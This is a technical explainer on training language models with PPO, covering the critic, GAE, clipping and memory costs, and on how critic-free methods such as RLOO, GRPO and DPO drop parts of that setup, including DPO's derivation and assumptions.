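# DPO, RLOO and GRPO: training language models without PPO's critic

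## How does PPO train a language model?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the first reinforcement learning algorithm to become standard for training language models on human preferences. It trains the language model alongside a second network, the critic (also called the value model), which reads a partial response and predicts the reward that the finished response will earn. PPO uses those predictions to work out which tokens, the word fragments that make up the text, went better than expected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are newer methods that do not use a critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO, though several recent critic-based methods have revived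 interest in them.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO at OpenAI and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, following a recipe that earlier researchers had tried on summarisation and on continuing text in a given style. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. (Not all of that is PPO's doing, since the supervised stage described below accounts for part of the gain.)

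In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Given a prompt $x$, it produces a response $y$ one token at a time. Each token $y_t$ is an action, and the state $s_t$ is the context at that moment: the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

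$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

### From demonstrations to a reward

InstructGPT's training had three stages, now known together as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the first, labellers wrote demonstrations of good answers, and Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This supervised fine-tuning produces a sensible starting policy for reinforcement learning. A frozen copy of that policy, called the reference model, is used later to keep the trained policy from moving too far from its starting point.

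In the second stage the labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and each pair has a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model turns a pair of scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

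Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that a labeller perceives each response's true reward plus some random error, and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of picking $y_w$ is exactly the expression above. Fitting the reward model then means maximising the likelihood of the observed choices, or equivalently minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs.

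The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every response's score leaves the loss unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine which score should be zero, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. The scores are a rough guide to what people like. Labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers held out from training about 70% of the time.

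That roughness matters in the third stage, where the policy learns to produce responses that score well. A policy under enough pressure will find text that the reward model overrates. To limit this, the training objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

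The average of the log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, hence the name KL penalty. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$. At that value, a 200-token response loses about one point of reward if the policy makes every token 28% more probable than the reference model does.

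The objective has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues also give:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

The best policy shifts the reference model's probabilities towards high-reward responses, and shifts them more when $\beta$ is small. Nobody can compute it directly, because the sum in the denominator runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, like Llama 3's, there are more than $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. PPO instead moves the policy towards the optimum in small steps, using only the responses it samples.

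### The policy gradient and its baseline

A score for a finished response doesn't by itself indicate how to change the weights. The policy gradient supplies the missing link with one identity from calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. Write $R(x,y)$ for the reward with the KL penalty already subtracted, and $J$ for its expected value on a prompt. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x,y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

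The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own samples, so a batch of responses gives an estimate of it. The recipe amounts to this: generate a response, find the direction in weight space that makes each of its tokens more probable, and move in that direction in proportion to the reward. The reward itself needs no derivative, which is why a rule or a test can take the reward model's place. (The penalty inside $R$ does depend on $\theta$. Differentiating it adds a term proportional to $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta]$, which is zero by the argument that follows.)

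The estimate is right on average but very noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. For any $b(s)$ that does not depend on the token $a$ that the policy is about to sample,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \big] = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so their gradients sum to zero and the baseline drops out of the average. The baseline $b$ cannot depend on the sampled token $a$, because then it could not come out of the sum. It can depend on the prompt and all the earlier tokens, and *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves the result in that general form.

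A baseline therefore adds no bias, but it does lower the variance of the gradient estimate. Suppose that a response is a single token, A or B, with probability ½ each, and that A earns 10 and B earns 11. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of B. Then $\nabla \log \pi$ is +½ when the policy samples B and −½ when it samples A. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate is +5.5 after a B and −5 after an A. These average to the correct 0.25, but each sample is off by 5.25, and half of the samples have the wrong sign. With a baseline of 10.5 subtracted from the reward, the estimate is 0.25 after either token (½ × ½ for B, −½ × −½ for A), so its variance is zero.

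The variance won't disappear completely in a real model, which has billions of weights and far more than two tokens to choose from, but subtracting a good baseline still reduces it. For a single weight, with $g = \nabla \log \pi$, the baseline that minimises the variance is $\mathbb{E}[R g^2]/\mathbb{E}[g^2]$. This is a weighted average of the reward, and the plain expected reward is usually close to it. The most useful baseline is therefore a good estimate of the reward the response was already expected to get. The reward minus this baseline is the advantage, which is positive for tokens that did better than the policy's average from that point and negative for tokens that did worse.

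### The critic and generalised advantage estimation

In most language-model training the reward comes once, at the last token. The labellers compared finished responses, so finished responses are all that the reward model has learned to score, and preference data of this kind do not pin down a score for half a sentence. Verifiable rewards have the same shape, since a program cannot check a final answer before there is one. Every earlier token gets a reward of zero, apart from its own share of the KL penalty. (Developers can also score intermediate reasoning steps, a practice known as process supervision, but that requires a separate source of scores.)

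A single reward at the end of a response doesn't show which of its several hundred tokens were responsible for it. This is the credit assignment problem. Methods without a critic don't address it within a response. They give every token the same advantage, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. PPO's critic $V_\phi(s_t)$, which has its own weights $\phi$, predicts the reward still to come from each partial response. If its prediction falls from 0.8 to 0.2 across one token of a mathematical argument, that token was probably a mistake.

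The critic is another language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. InstructGPT's critic had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model, which already mapped text to a score. Ouyang and colleagues used the same size of critic for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, partly because a 175-billion-parameter critic would have needed much more compute and reward models of that size trained less stably.

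To turn predictions into advantages, PPO begins with the one-step surprise at each token, which reinforcement learning researchers call the temporal-difference residual:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, and the value after the last token is zero. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks distant rewards; language-model training normally sets it to 1, as InstructGPT's did. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the subject of the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, adds up the current surprise and all the later ones, with weights that decay at a rate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

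$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage estimate is just $\delta_t$. PPO then evaluates each token entirely by the critic's value estimate for the state it led to, except for the last token, which receives the real reward. At $\lambda = 1$ with no discount, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel in pairs and leave $\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} r_{t+l} - V_\phi(s_t)$, the observed reward minus a baseline.

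For example, suppose a three-token response ends in a wrong answer and gets a reward of 0, and we ignore the KL penalty. If the critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.8 before the second and 0.2 before the third, the surprises are +0.3, −0.6 and −0.2.

| λ | Advantage of token 1 | Advantage of token 2 | Advantage of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| 0.95 | −0.45 | −0.79 | −0.20 |
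| 1 | −0.50 | −0.80 | −0.20 |

At $\lambda = 0$, the first token gets a positive advantage for reaching a promising position, and the second gets a negative one for spoiling it. At $\lambda = 1$, the first token's advantage is also lowered by the later failure, which it may not have caused. This effect averages out over many samples, but it makes each individual estimate noisier.

Setting $\lambda = 0$ works well only if the critic is accurate. Suppose that the 0.8 is an error and the true expectation is 0.5. The first token's advantage should then be zero, but it is +0.3 every time, and more sampling doesn't correct it. At $\lambda = 1$, the first token's advantage doesn't depend on the 0.8, which is used only as the second token's baseline. An error there adds variance but no bias. Using a later prediction in place of the observed outcome is called bootstrapping, and $\lambda$ controls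 how much PPO bootstraps.

In the 2015 paper's robot-walking experiments, values of $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and the bias at $\lambda = 0$ was prohibitive. That range may not transfer to language models, because those experiments used networks with three small hidden layers and gave rewards at every step. If the only reward comes at the end of a 100-token response, $\lambda = 0.95$ gives it a weight of only 0.006 in the first token's advantage estimate, so the estimates for early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic.

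### The probability ratio and the clip

Generating responses is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, and the policy gradient formula assumes that it is. PPO corrects for the mismatch with the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

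where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. Maximising $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ gives the ordinary policy gradient when the ratio is 1. Further away, it tempts the optimiser into huge changes, since raising the ratio of a token with a positive advantage always raises the objective. The clipped objective of Schulman and colleagues removes the temptation:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[ \min\big( \rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t \big) \right]$$

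With the usual $\epsilon = 0.2$, suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is +1, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat above that, so the token contributes no further gradient. If its advantage is −1, the objective is flat below 0.08. Taking the minimum makes the clip one-sided. If updates for other tokens have pushed the token with advantage +1 down to 0.07, its ratio is 0.7, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient still pushes the probability back up. A ratio can still leave the clipping range, because all tokens share the same weights and clipping only removes the token's own gradient for moving further out.

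The 2017 evidence for clipping comes from seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO scored 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no constraint. The best variant with a KL penalty in place of the clip scored 0.74. That penalty kept each updated policy close to the one just before it, as the clip does. InstructGPT uses a different KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the supervised model throughout training, and combines it with the clip.

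### One PPO step

PPO for language models uses four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. One pass through the training loop goes as follows, with InstructGPT's settings where Ouyang and colleagues report them.

1. The policy generates a batch of 512 responses, sampling them token by token up to a limit of about 1,000 tokens each.
2. The reward model reads each prompt with its finished response and returns one score. If the reward is verifiable, a rule or test does this instead and the reward model is unnecessary.
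3. The policy and the reference model each compute the log-probability of every token in the responses. The text already exists, so one pass over it suffices. The policy's figures become the denominators of the probability ratios. The gap between the two models gives each token's KL penalty, $-\beta \log(\pi_{\text{old}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the last token also receives the reward model's score.
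4. The critic reads the responses and predicts, at every token, the reward still to come after KL penalties.
5. GAE combines rewards and predictions into an advantage for every token, working backwards from the end. This is plain arithmetic and uses no model.
6. The policy goes through the batch in eight minibatches of 64 responses. For each one it recomputes the token probabilities, forms the ratios and takes a gradient step on the clipped objective. InstructGPT's policy saw each response once; the robotics version of PPO made several passes.
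7. The critic takes gradient steps of its own, to reduce the squared error between its predictions and a target. The target can be the reward that actually followed each token, or the GAE advantage added to the old prediction.

The advantages in step 5 must be computed with the critic as it was before step 7. Schulman and colleagues (2015) explain why with an extreme case. If the critic first fitted the batch perfectly, every surprise $\delta_t$ would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the batch.

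The updated policy then generates the next batch. InstructGPT's training repeated this loop about 500 times, generating 256,000 responses in total. Training changes only the policy and the critic, but every round uses all four models, which is why PPO needs a lot of memory and time.

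## What do PPO's four models cost?

Most of PPO's memory goes to the two models it trains, the policy and the critic. The frozen reference and reward models need only their weights, at 2 bytes each in the usual 16-bit formats. A model in training needs several more numbers for every weight. Most developers use Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages per weight. They also train in mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits but keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, so that small updates survive rounding. For each weight, the GPUs then hold:

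- the 16-bit weight (2 bytes)
- its gradient (2 bytes)
- the 32-bit master copy (4 bytes)
- a running average of the gradient (4 bytes)
- a running average of the squared gradient (4 bytes)

Each weight in training takes 16 bytes in total, eight times as much memory as a frozen weight. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB in training and 14 GB when frozen.

### A ledger for four equal models

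If all four models have 7 billion parameters, PPO needs 252 GB. The same calculation gives the following totals for the other methods, in gigabytes.

| Method | Policy | Critic | Reference model | Reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 112 | 112 | 14 | 14 | 252 |
| PPO, verifiable reward | 112 | 112 | 14 | – | 238 |
| PPO, verifiable reward, no reference model | 112 | 112 | – | – | 224 |
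| RLOO or GRPO | 112 | – | 14 | 14 | 140 |
| RLOO or GRPO, verifiable reward | 112 | – | 14 | – | 126 |
| RLOO or GRPO, verifiable reward, no reference model | 112 | – | – | – | 112 |
| DPO | 112 | – | 14 | – | 126 |
| DPO, reference probabilities computed beforehand | 112 | – | – | – | 112 |

A fair comparison uses rows with the same kind of reward and the same choice about the reference model. Between such rows, dropping the critic saves 44%, 47% or 50% of the memory. GRPO with a verifiable reward (126 GB) also needs half the memory of the full PPO in the top row (252 GB), but 14 GB of that saving comes from omitting the reward model, which PPO doesn't need either when a program can check the answer.

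The rows without a reference model are realistic. Wei and colleagues trained their language models with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, so their PPO runs needed two models in memory and their GRPO runs needed one.

DPO can train without a loaded reference model for a different reason. Its training responses are fixed in advance, so a team can run the reference model over the dataset once, store one log-probability per response and unload the model. PPO, RLOO and GRPO can't compute these log-probabilities in advance because the policy generates their responses during training.

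Even the set-up in the bottom row needs more memory than one 80 GB GPU has. With 7-billion-parameter models, full PPO needs at least four such GPUs, and RLOO with a reward model needs at least two. The totals grow in proportion to model size, so with 70-billion-parameter models full PPO needs 2,520 GB and RLOO with a reward model needs 1,400 GB.

RLOO drops one model from PPO, but some descriptions of it say two. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, a study of racial bias in language models after preference training, list a policy, a reference model and a reward model for RLOO, and then credit it with "2 fewer models" than PPO. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, the paper that proposed RLOO for training on human preferences, count one fewer, which is right. DPO is the method that drops two, the critic and the reward model. (It's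 an easy slip to make with verifiable rewards, where a GRPO run with two models sits next to the textbook picture of PPO with four.)

### When the critic is smaller than the policy

The ledger assumes four models of the same size. That is a common arrangement: Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PVPO*, describe the critic as typically as large as the policy. InstructGPT was different. Because Ouyang and colleagues kept the critic and the reward model at 6 billion parameters throughout, the critic's share of the memory depended on the policy next to it. At the same number of bytes per weight, the totals would be:

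| InstructGPT policy | With the critic | Without it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 131 GB | 35 GB | 73% |
| 6 billion | 216 GB | 120 GB | 44% |
| 175 billion | 3,258 GB | 3,162 GB | 3% |

Removing the critic would therefore have saved almost no memory for the largest InstructGPT model, where memory was scarcest. The memory argument against critics applies mainly to large ones. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, a 1-billion-parameter critic adds 16 GB to RLOO's 140 GB, an increase of 11%.

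### What the ledger leaves out

These figures include only what a run keeps in memory from start to finish. Generating text and computing gradients take additional working memory, which grows with the length and number of the responses.

While the policy generates text, it stores the attention keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In a 7-billion-parameter model built like Llama 2, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer for each of the key and the value, the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token. Generating 512 responses of 1,000 tokens at once would take 268 GB, more than PPO's four models combined. Newer models shrink the cache several-fold by sharing keys and values between attention heads, and generating fewer responses at a time also reduces its size. The critic doesn't add to this memory use because it never generates text.

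The critic adds activations, the intermediate results that a model stores until it has computed the gradient. It trains on the same text as the policy, so it stores nearly as many. The policy stores somewhat more because it outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary at each position, while the critic outputs one number. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, those scores alone take about 0.5 MB per position at 32 bits.

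Many teams also generate text with separate software built for speed, which holds its own copy of the policy. This copy takes another 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the total is higher if several GPUs each hold a copy.

Sharding reduces the memory each GPU needs. In ordinary data-parallel training, every GPU processes different examples but stores the whole model, its gradients and its optimiser state. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) removed this duplication in *ZeRO* by splitting the stored state across the GPUs, and trained models of over 100 billion parameters on 400 GPUs. With perfect sharding, the critic's 112 GB becomes 14 GB per GPU on a machine with eight GPUs, and less than 2 GB per GPU on a cluster of 64. Dropping the critic may therefore determine whether a run fits on a single machine, but it matters much less on a large cluster.

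Offloading moves a model to the computer's ordinary memory while it is idle. The reference model, the reward model and Adam's running averages are all unused while the policy generates. Moving them out can lower PPO's peak memory use considerably, but they have to be copied back and forth in every round.

### Measured savings

The best-known measurement comes from Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), which announced an RLOO trainer for TRL, the company's open-source training library. In its tests, RLOO used roughly 50–70% less GPU memory than PPO, depending on model size. It ran twice as fast with 1-billion-parameter models and up to three times as fast with 6.9-billion-parameter ones.

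Removing the critic can't explain all of this. If the critic is no larger than the policy, removing it can at most halve the memory, because the policy remains, with its own optimiser state and activations. Training such a critic also takes no more computation than training the policy, so removing it can at most double the speed for a given number of responses. Any larger gain must come from something else, such as the larger batches that fit into the freed memory or differences between the two pieces of software. The figures describe what TRL's users could expect in mid-2024, and they probably overstate how much memory and time a critic takes in general.

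A newer measurement gives a much smaller number. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to carry out tasks by running commands in a sandboxed computer. They used between 8 and 24 H100 GPUs per run. At the largest batch size, 2,048 trajectories per update, GRPO reached the same accuracy as PPO with 18–29% fewer GPU-hours. (At smaller batch sizes PPO was the more accurate of the two, so the saving there came at a price.)

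Those GPU-hours are estimates of what an efficient implementation would need. Wei and colleagues include generation, policy training, critic training and copying updated weights to the GPUs that generate. They leave out idle time, evaluation and the critic's preliminary training before reinforcement learning, which took about 50 GPU-hours for these tasks. All the PPO runs shared the resulting critic, but a team that trains only once would have to add the full amount to its total.

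### Where the time goes

The saving is modest because generation takes about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours in these runs, by the same estimate. These trajectories could run to 65,536 tokens and 64 turns, and generation probably takes a smaller share when responses are short.

Generation is slow because the policy has to finish one token before it can start on the next, and the GPU reads all the weights from its memory for every token. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so reading the 14 GB of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 4 milliseconds. A 1,000-token response takes at least 4 seconds. A training pass over the same response takes about a tenth of a second because it processes all 1,000 tokens in parallel. Generating many responses side by side lets them share each read of the weights, but their KV caches limit how many fit in memory. An agent also has to wait for its commands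 to run, which took 2.6 seconds per turn in the sandbox that Wei and colleagues measured.

The critic reads a response only after the policy has finished it, so generation takes just as long without a critic as with one. Suppose a GRPO run takes 100 GPU-hours, 80 for generation and 20 for updating the policy. Training a critic of the same size as the policy adds about 20 more, so PPO takes about 120. Dropping the critic therefore saves about 17%.

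This is close to the bottom of the measured range of 18–29%. Part of the rest probably comes from a side effect of GRPO's baseline. If all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, none did better than the others, so their advantages are all zero and the trainer can skip them, whereas PPO trains its policy on every response.

Dropping the critic can even make generation take longer. RLOO and GRPO take their baseline from other responses to the same prompt, so they need at least two responses per prompt, while PPO needs only one. If the team keeps the batch at 512 responses, generation takes about the same time whether the policy answers 512 prompts once or 32 prompts 16 times each. If the team instead keeps all 512 prompts and samples 16 responses to each, the policy has to generate 8,192 responses.

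Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that RLOO's baseline requires extra sampling time, and Feng and colleagues object that group-based methods usually need more responses to perform well, which greatly increases the computation they require. Feng and colleagues' method, PVPO, samples the reference model in advance and uses its average reward on each prompt as the baseline, so the baseline's quality no longer depends on how many responses the policy generates during training. Generating the advance samples also takes computation, however. In their question-answering experiments, they drew five per prompt, the same number that the policy generated in training.

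DPO is the only one of these methods that generates nothing during training. Each step consists of passes over text that already exists, so where generation is 80% of the work, DPO avoids a much larger cost than GRPO does. (The responses in its dataset had to come from somewhere, of course, and people or another model had to compare them.)

### Making the critic cheaper

Developers who keep the critic can also reduce its memory use. Each of its weights takes 16 bytes, but 14 of those are needed only if the weight is being trained, so the obvious way to save memory is to train fewer weights. Wei and colleagues do this on a small scale by freezing some of the critic's attention layers during reinforcement learning.

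Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) goes much further. It freezes the whole model and adds a small trainable correction, called an adapter, to its weight matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the model uses

$$W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $A$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, and the rank $k$ is small. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $k = 16$, $W$ has 16.8 million weights and the adapter has 131,072, less than 1% as many. (Barnhart and colleagues used rank 16 for all their training.) Adapters on every attention and feed-forward matrix of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model come to about 40 million weights, which take 0.64 GB in training. Full training takes 112 GB.

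With adapters, several models can also share one frozen set of weights. Switching off the policy's adapter leaves the reference model, and switching on the critic's adapter lets the same frozen weights predict rewards. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) introduced Hydra-RLHF, a version of PPO built on this idea. It keeps the critic but merges the reference model and the reward model into one network, and it switches between adapters as PPO moves from one task to the next. This freed memory for larger batches, and training became up to 65% faster per sample.

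In the extreme case, all four models share one frozen 7-billion-parameter network, with trainable adapters for the policy and the critic and a frozen one for the reward model. The network takes 14 GB, the policy and critic adapters take 0.64 GB each, and the reward model's adapter takes 0.08 GB, for a total of about 15.4 GB. Dropping the critic would save only 4% of that, so memory is hardly a reason for a team that trains this way to give it up.

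LoRA reduces training time less than it reduces memory use. A training pass still has to carry the gradient back through all the frozen layers and skips only computing gradients for the frozen weights themselves, so it needs about two thirds of the arithmetic of full training. *Efficient RLHF* describes PPO with ordinary LoRA as needing a lot of computing resources, which is why Hydra-RLHF was developed.

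To save computation as well, the policy and the critic can share a single trainable network with two output layers, one for token probabilities and one for the predicted reward. A single pass then produces both, and the critic adds only the 4,000 or so weights in its output layer. Wei and colleagues cite SAPO, a 2026 method for training agents, that shares the policy's network this way. However, the two tasks can interfere, because the error in the reward predictions now changes the same weights that produce the text. Developers have to decide how heavily to count that error against the policy's own objective.

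A small separate critic, like the one in the largest InstructGPT, avoids the interference and saves both memory and computation. It is a good option if a small model can predict the rewards of a large one accurately enough.

### Tuning and instability

Complaints about PPO go beyond memory and GPU time. Ahmadian and colleagues begin their case for RLOO with the need to load up to four models, but they also describe PPO as unstable, sensitive and hard to tune well without niche expertise. They see DPO and its relatives as attempts to avoid these difficulties by giving up reinforcement learning. Barnhart and colleagues attribute DPO's growing popularity to its lower memory needs. According to Wei and colleagues, the open-source developers who dropped critics cite memory, simpler code and the critic's unreliable predictions as reasons.

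A critic has its own settings: a learning rate, a number of passes over each batch, a value of $\lambda$ for its training targets (which may differ from the policy's), and a length for any preliminary training. Wei and colleagues tried two learning rates for the critic and either one or two passes over each batch, which makes four possible combinations. One of their PPO runs at the smallest batch size for the sandbox tasks took 91 GPU-hours, so running all four in full at that size would take 364.

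Methods without a critic need tuning too. RLOO and GRPO have a group size to choose, and all the methods have a learning rate. But they don't train a second model that can fail while the policy is training well. A team that restarts training after the critic fails has to generate all its responses again, so these failures waste more compute as generation takes up more of each run.

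## How does DPO remove the reward model and the critic?

DPO trains the policy on pairs of responses with an ordinary classification loss that needs neither a reward model nor a critic. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives this loss from the same KL-penalised objective that InstructGPT's developers maximised with PPO. They first fitted a reward model to labellers' comparisons, then searched for the best policy under that reward. Given $\beta$ and the reference model, each reward has exactly one best policy, so the reward can be written in terms of the policy, and DPO can fit the policy to the comparisons directly.

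### From the best policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the optimal policy given earlier. Write $Z(x)$ for its denominator, the sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

To see why this policy is optimal, replace $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ with $Z\pi^*$ in the training objective. For any policy $\pi$ and a single prompt, this gives

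$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, and the highest score any policy can reach on this prompt is $\beta \log Z(x)$.

Next, take the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

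$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, $Z$ is 1.86 and the best policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Dividing these by the reference probabilities and taking logarithms gives +0.38 and −0.62. Adding $\log Z = 0.62$ to each recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

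With real text nobody can compute $Z(x)$. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. They have the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

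(The same cancellation works for rankings of three or more responses under the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry.)

The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and looks for the weights that make the labellers' choices most likely. Write $h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for a response's log-ratio. DPO then minimises

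$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l) \big) \Big]$$

This is the loss used to train InstructGPT's reward model, with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the reward model's score.

### The implicit reward

The quantity in the score's place is the implicit reward:

$$\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta\, h_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

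Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward can be written in this form by adding a constant for each prompt, as long as $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every response a non-zero probability. Adding these constants changes neither the comparison probabilities nor the optimal policy. Exactly one choice of constants gives an implicit reward. In the two-response example, that reward has values +0.38 and −0.62.

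$\beta$ still controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, although the KL penalty doesn't appear as a separate term. A modelled preference of 73% requires the implicit rewards to differ by 1. The two log-ratios must therefore differ by 10 when $\beta = 0.1$, but only by 2 when $\beta = 0.5$. A larger $\beta$ lets the policy fit the same preferences while staying closer to the reference model.

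A policy trained this way can also score responses, since its implicit reward is available for any text. It tends to score them less accurately than a separate reward model does, especially on text unlike its training data. Yet the two kinds of model can share the same data, loss and starting network, and differ only in how they compute the score. Theory and experiments by Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, suggest that the gap arises because implicit reward models rely more on superficial token-level cues.

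### What the equivalence assumes

The algebra is exact, but three assumptions stand between it and the claim that DPO finds the policy PPO was looking for.

DPO assumes that labellers choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but they may not, even if each of them is consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three labellers rank three responses, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A separate reward model fails on it too, so this is not a reason to choose PPO over DPO.

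The comparisons also have to cover the responses that the policy might produce, because the loss contains only the probabilities of responses in the dataset. In another of Zeng and colleagues' examples, the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C a probability of zero, and the only comparison favours A over B. The loss is as low as possible once the policy gives B a probability of zero, however it divides the rest between A and C. The policy can therefore minimise the loss while putting 90% on C, which the reference model would never produce. The explicit KL penalty in PPO's objective rules this out.

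Finally, the network must be able to represent the optimum, and training must find it. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the best of all possible probability distributions, but a real policy can represent only some of them. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) shows that when the policy, the reward model or both are too limited, either DPO or the two-stage route through a reward model can do better, depending on which model is limited. The reward can also be easier to learn than the policy that maximises it. In a case the paper constructs, where data is limited and few features determine the true reward, the two-stage route needs significantly fewer samples than DPO to recover a useful reward.

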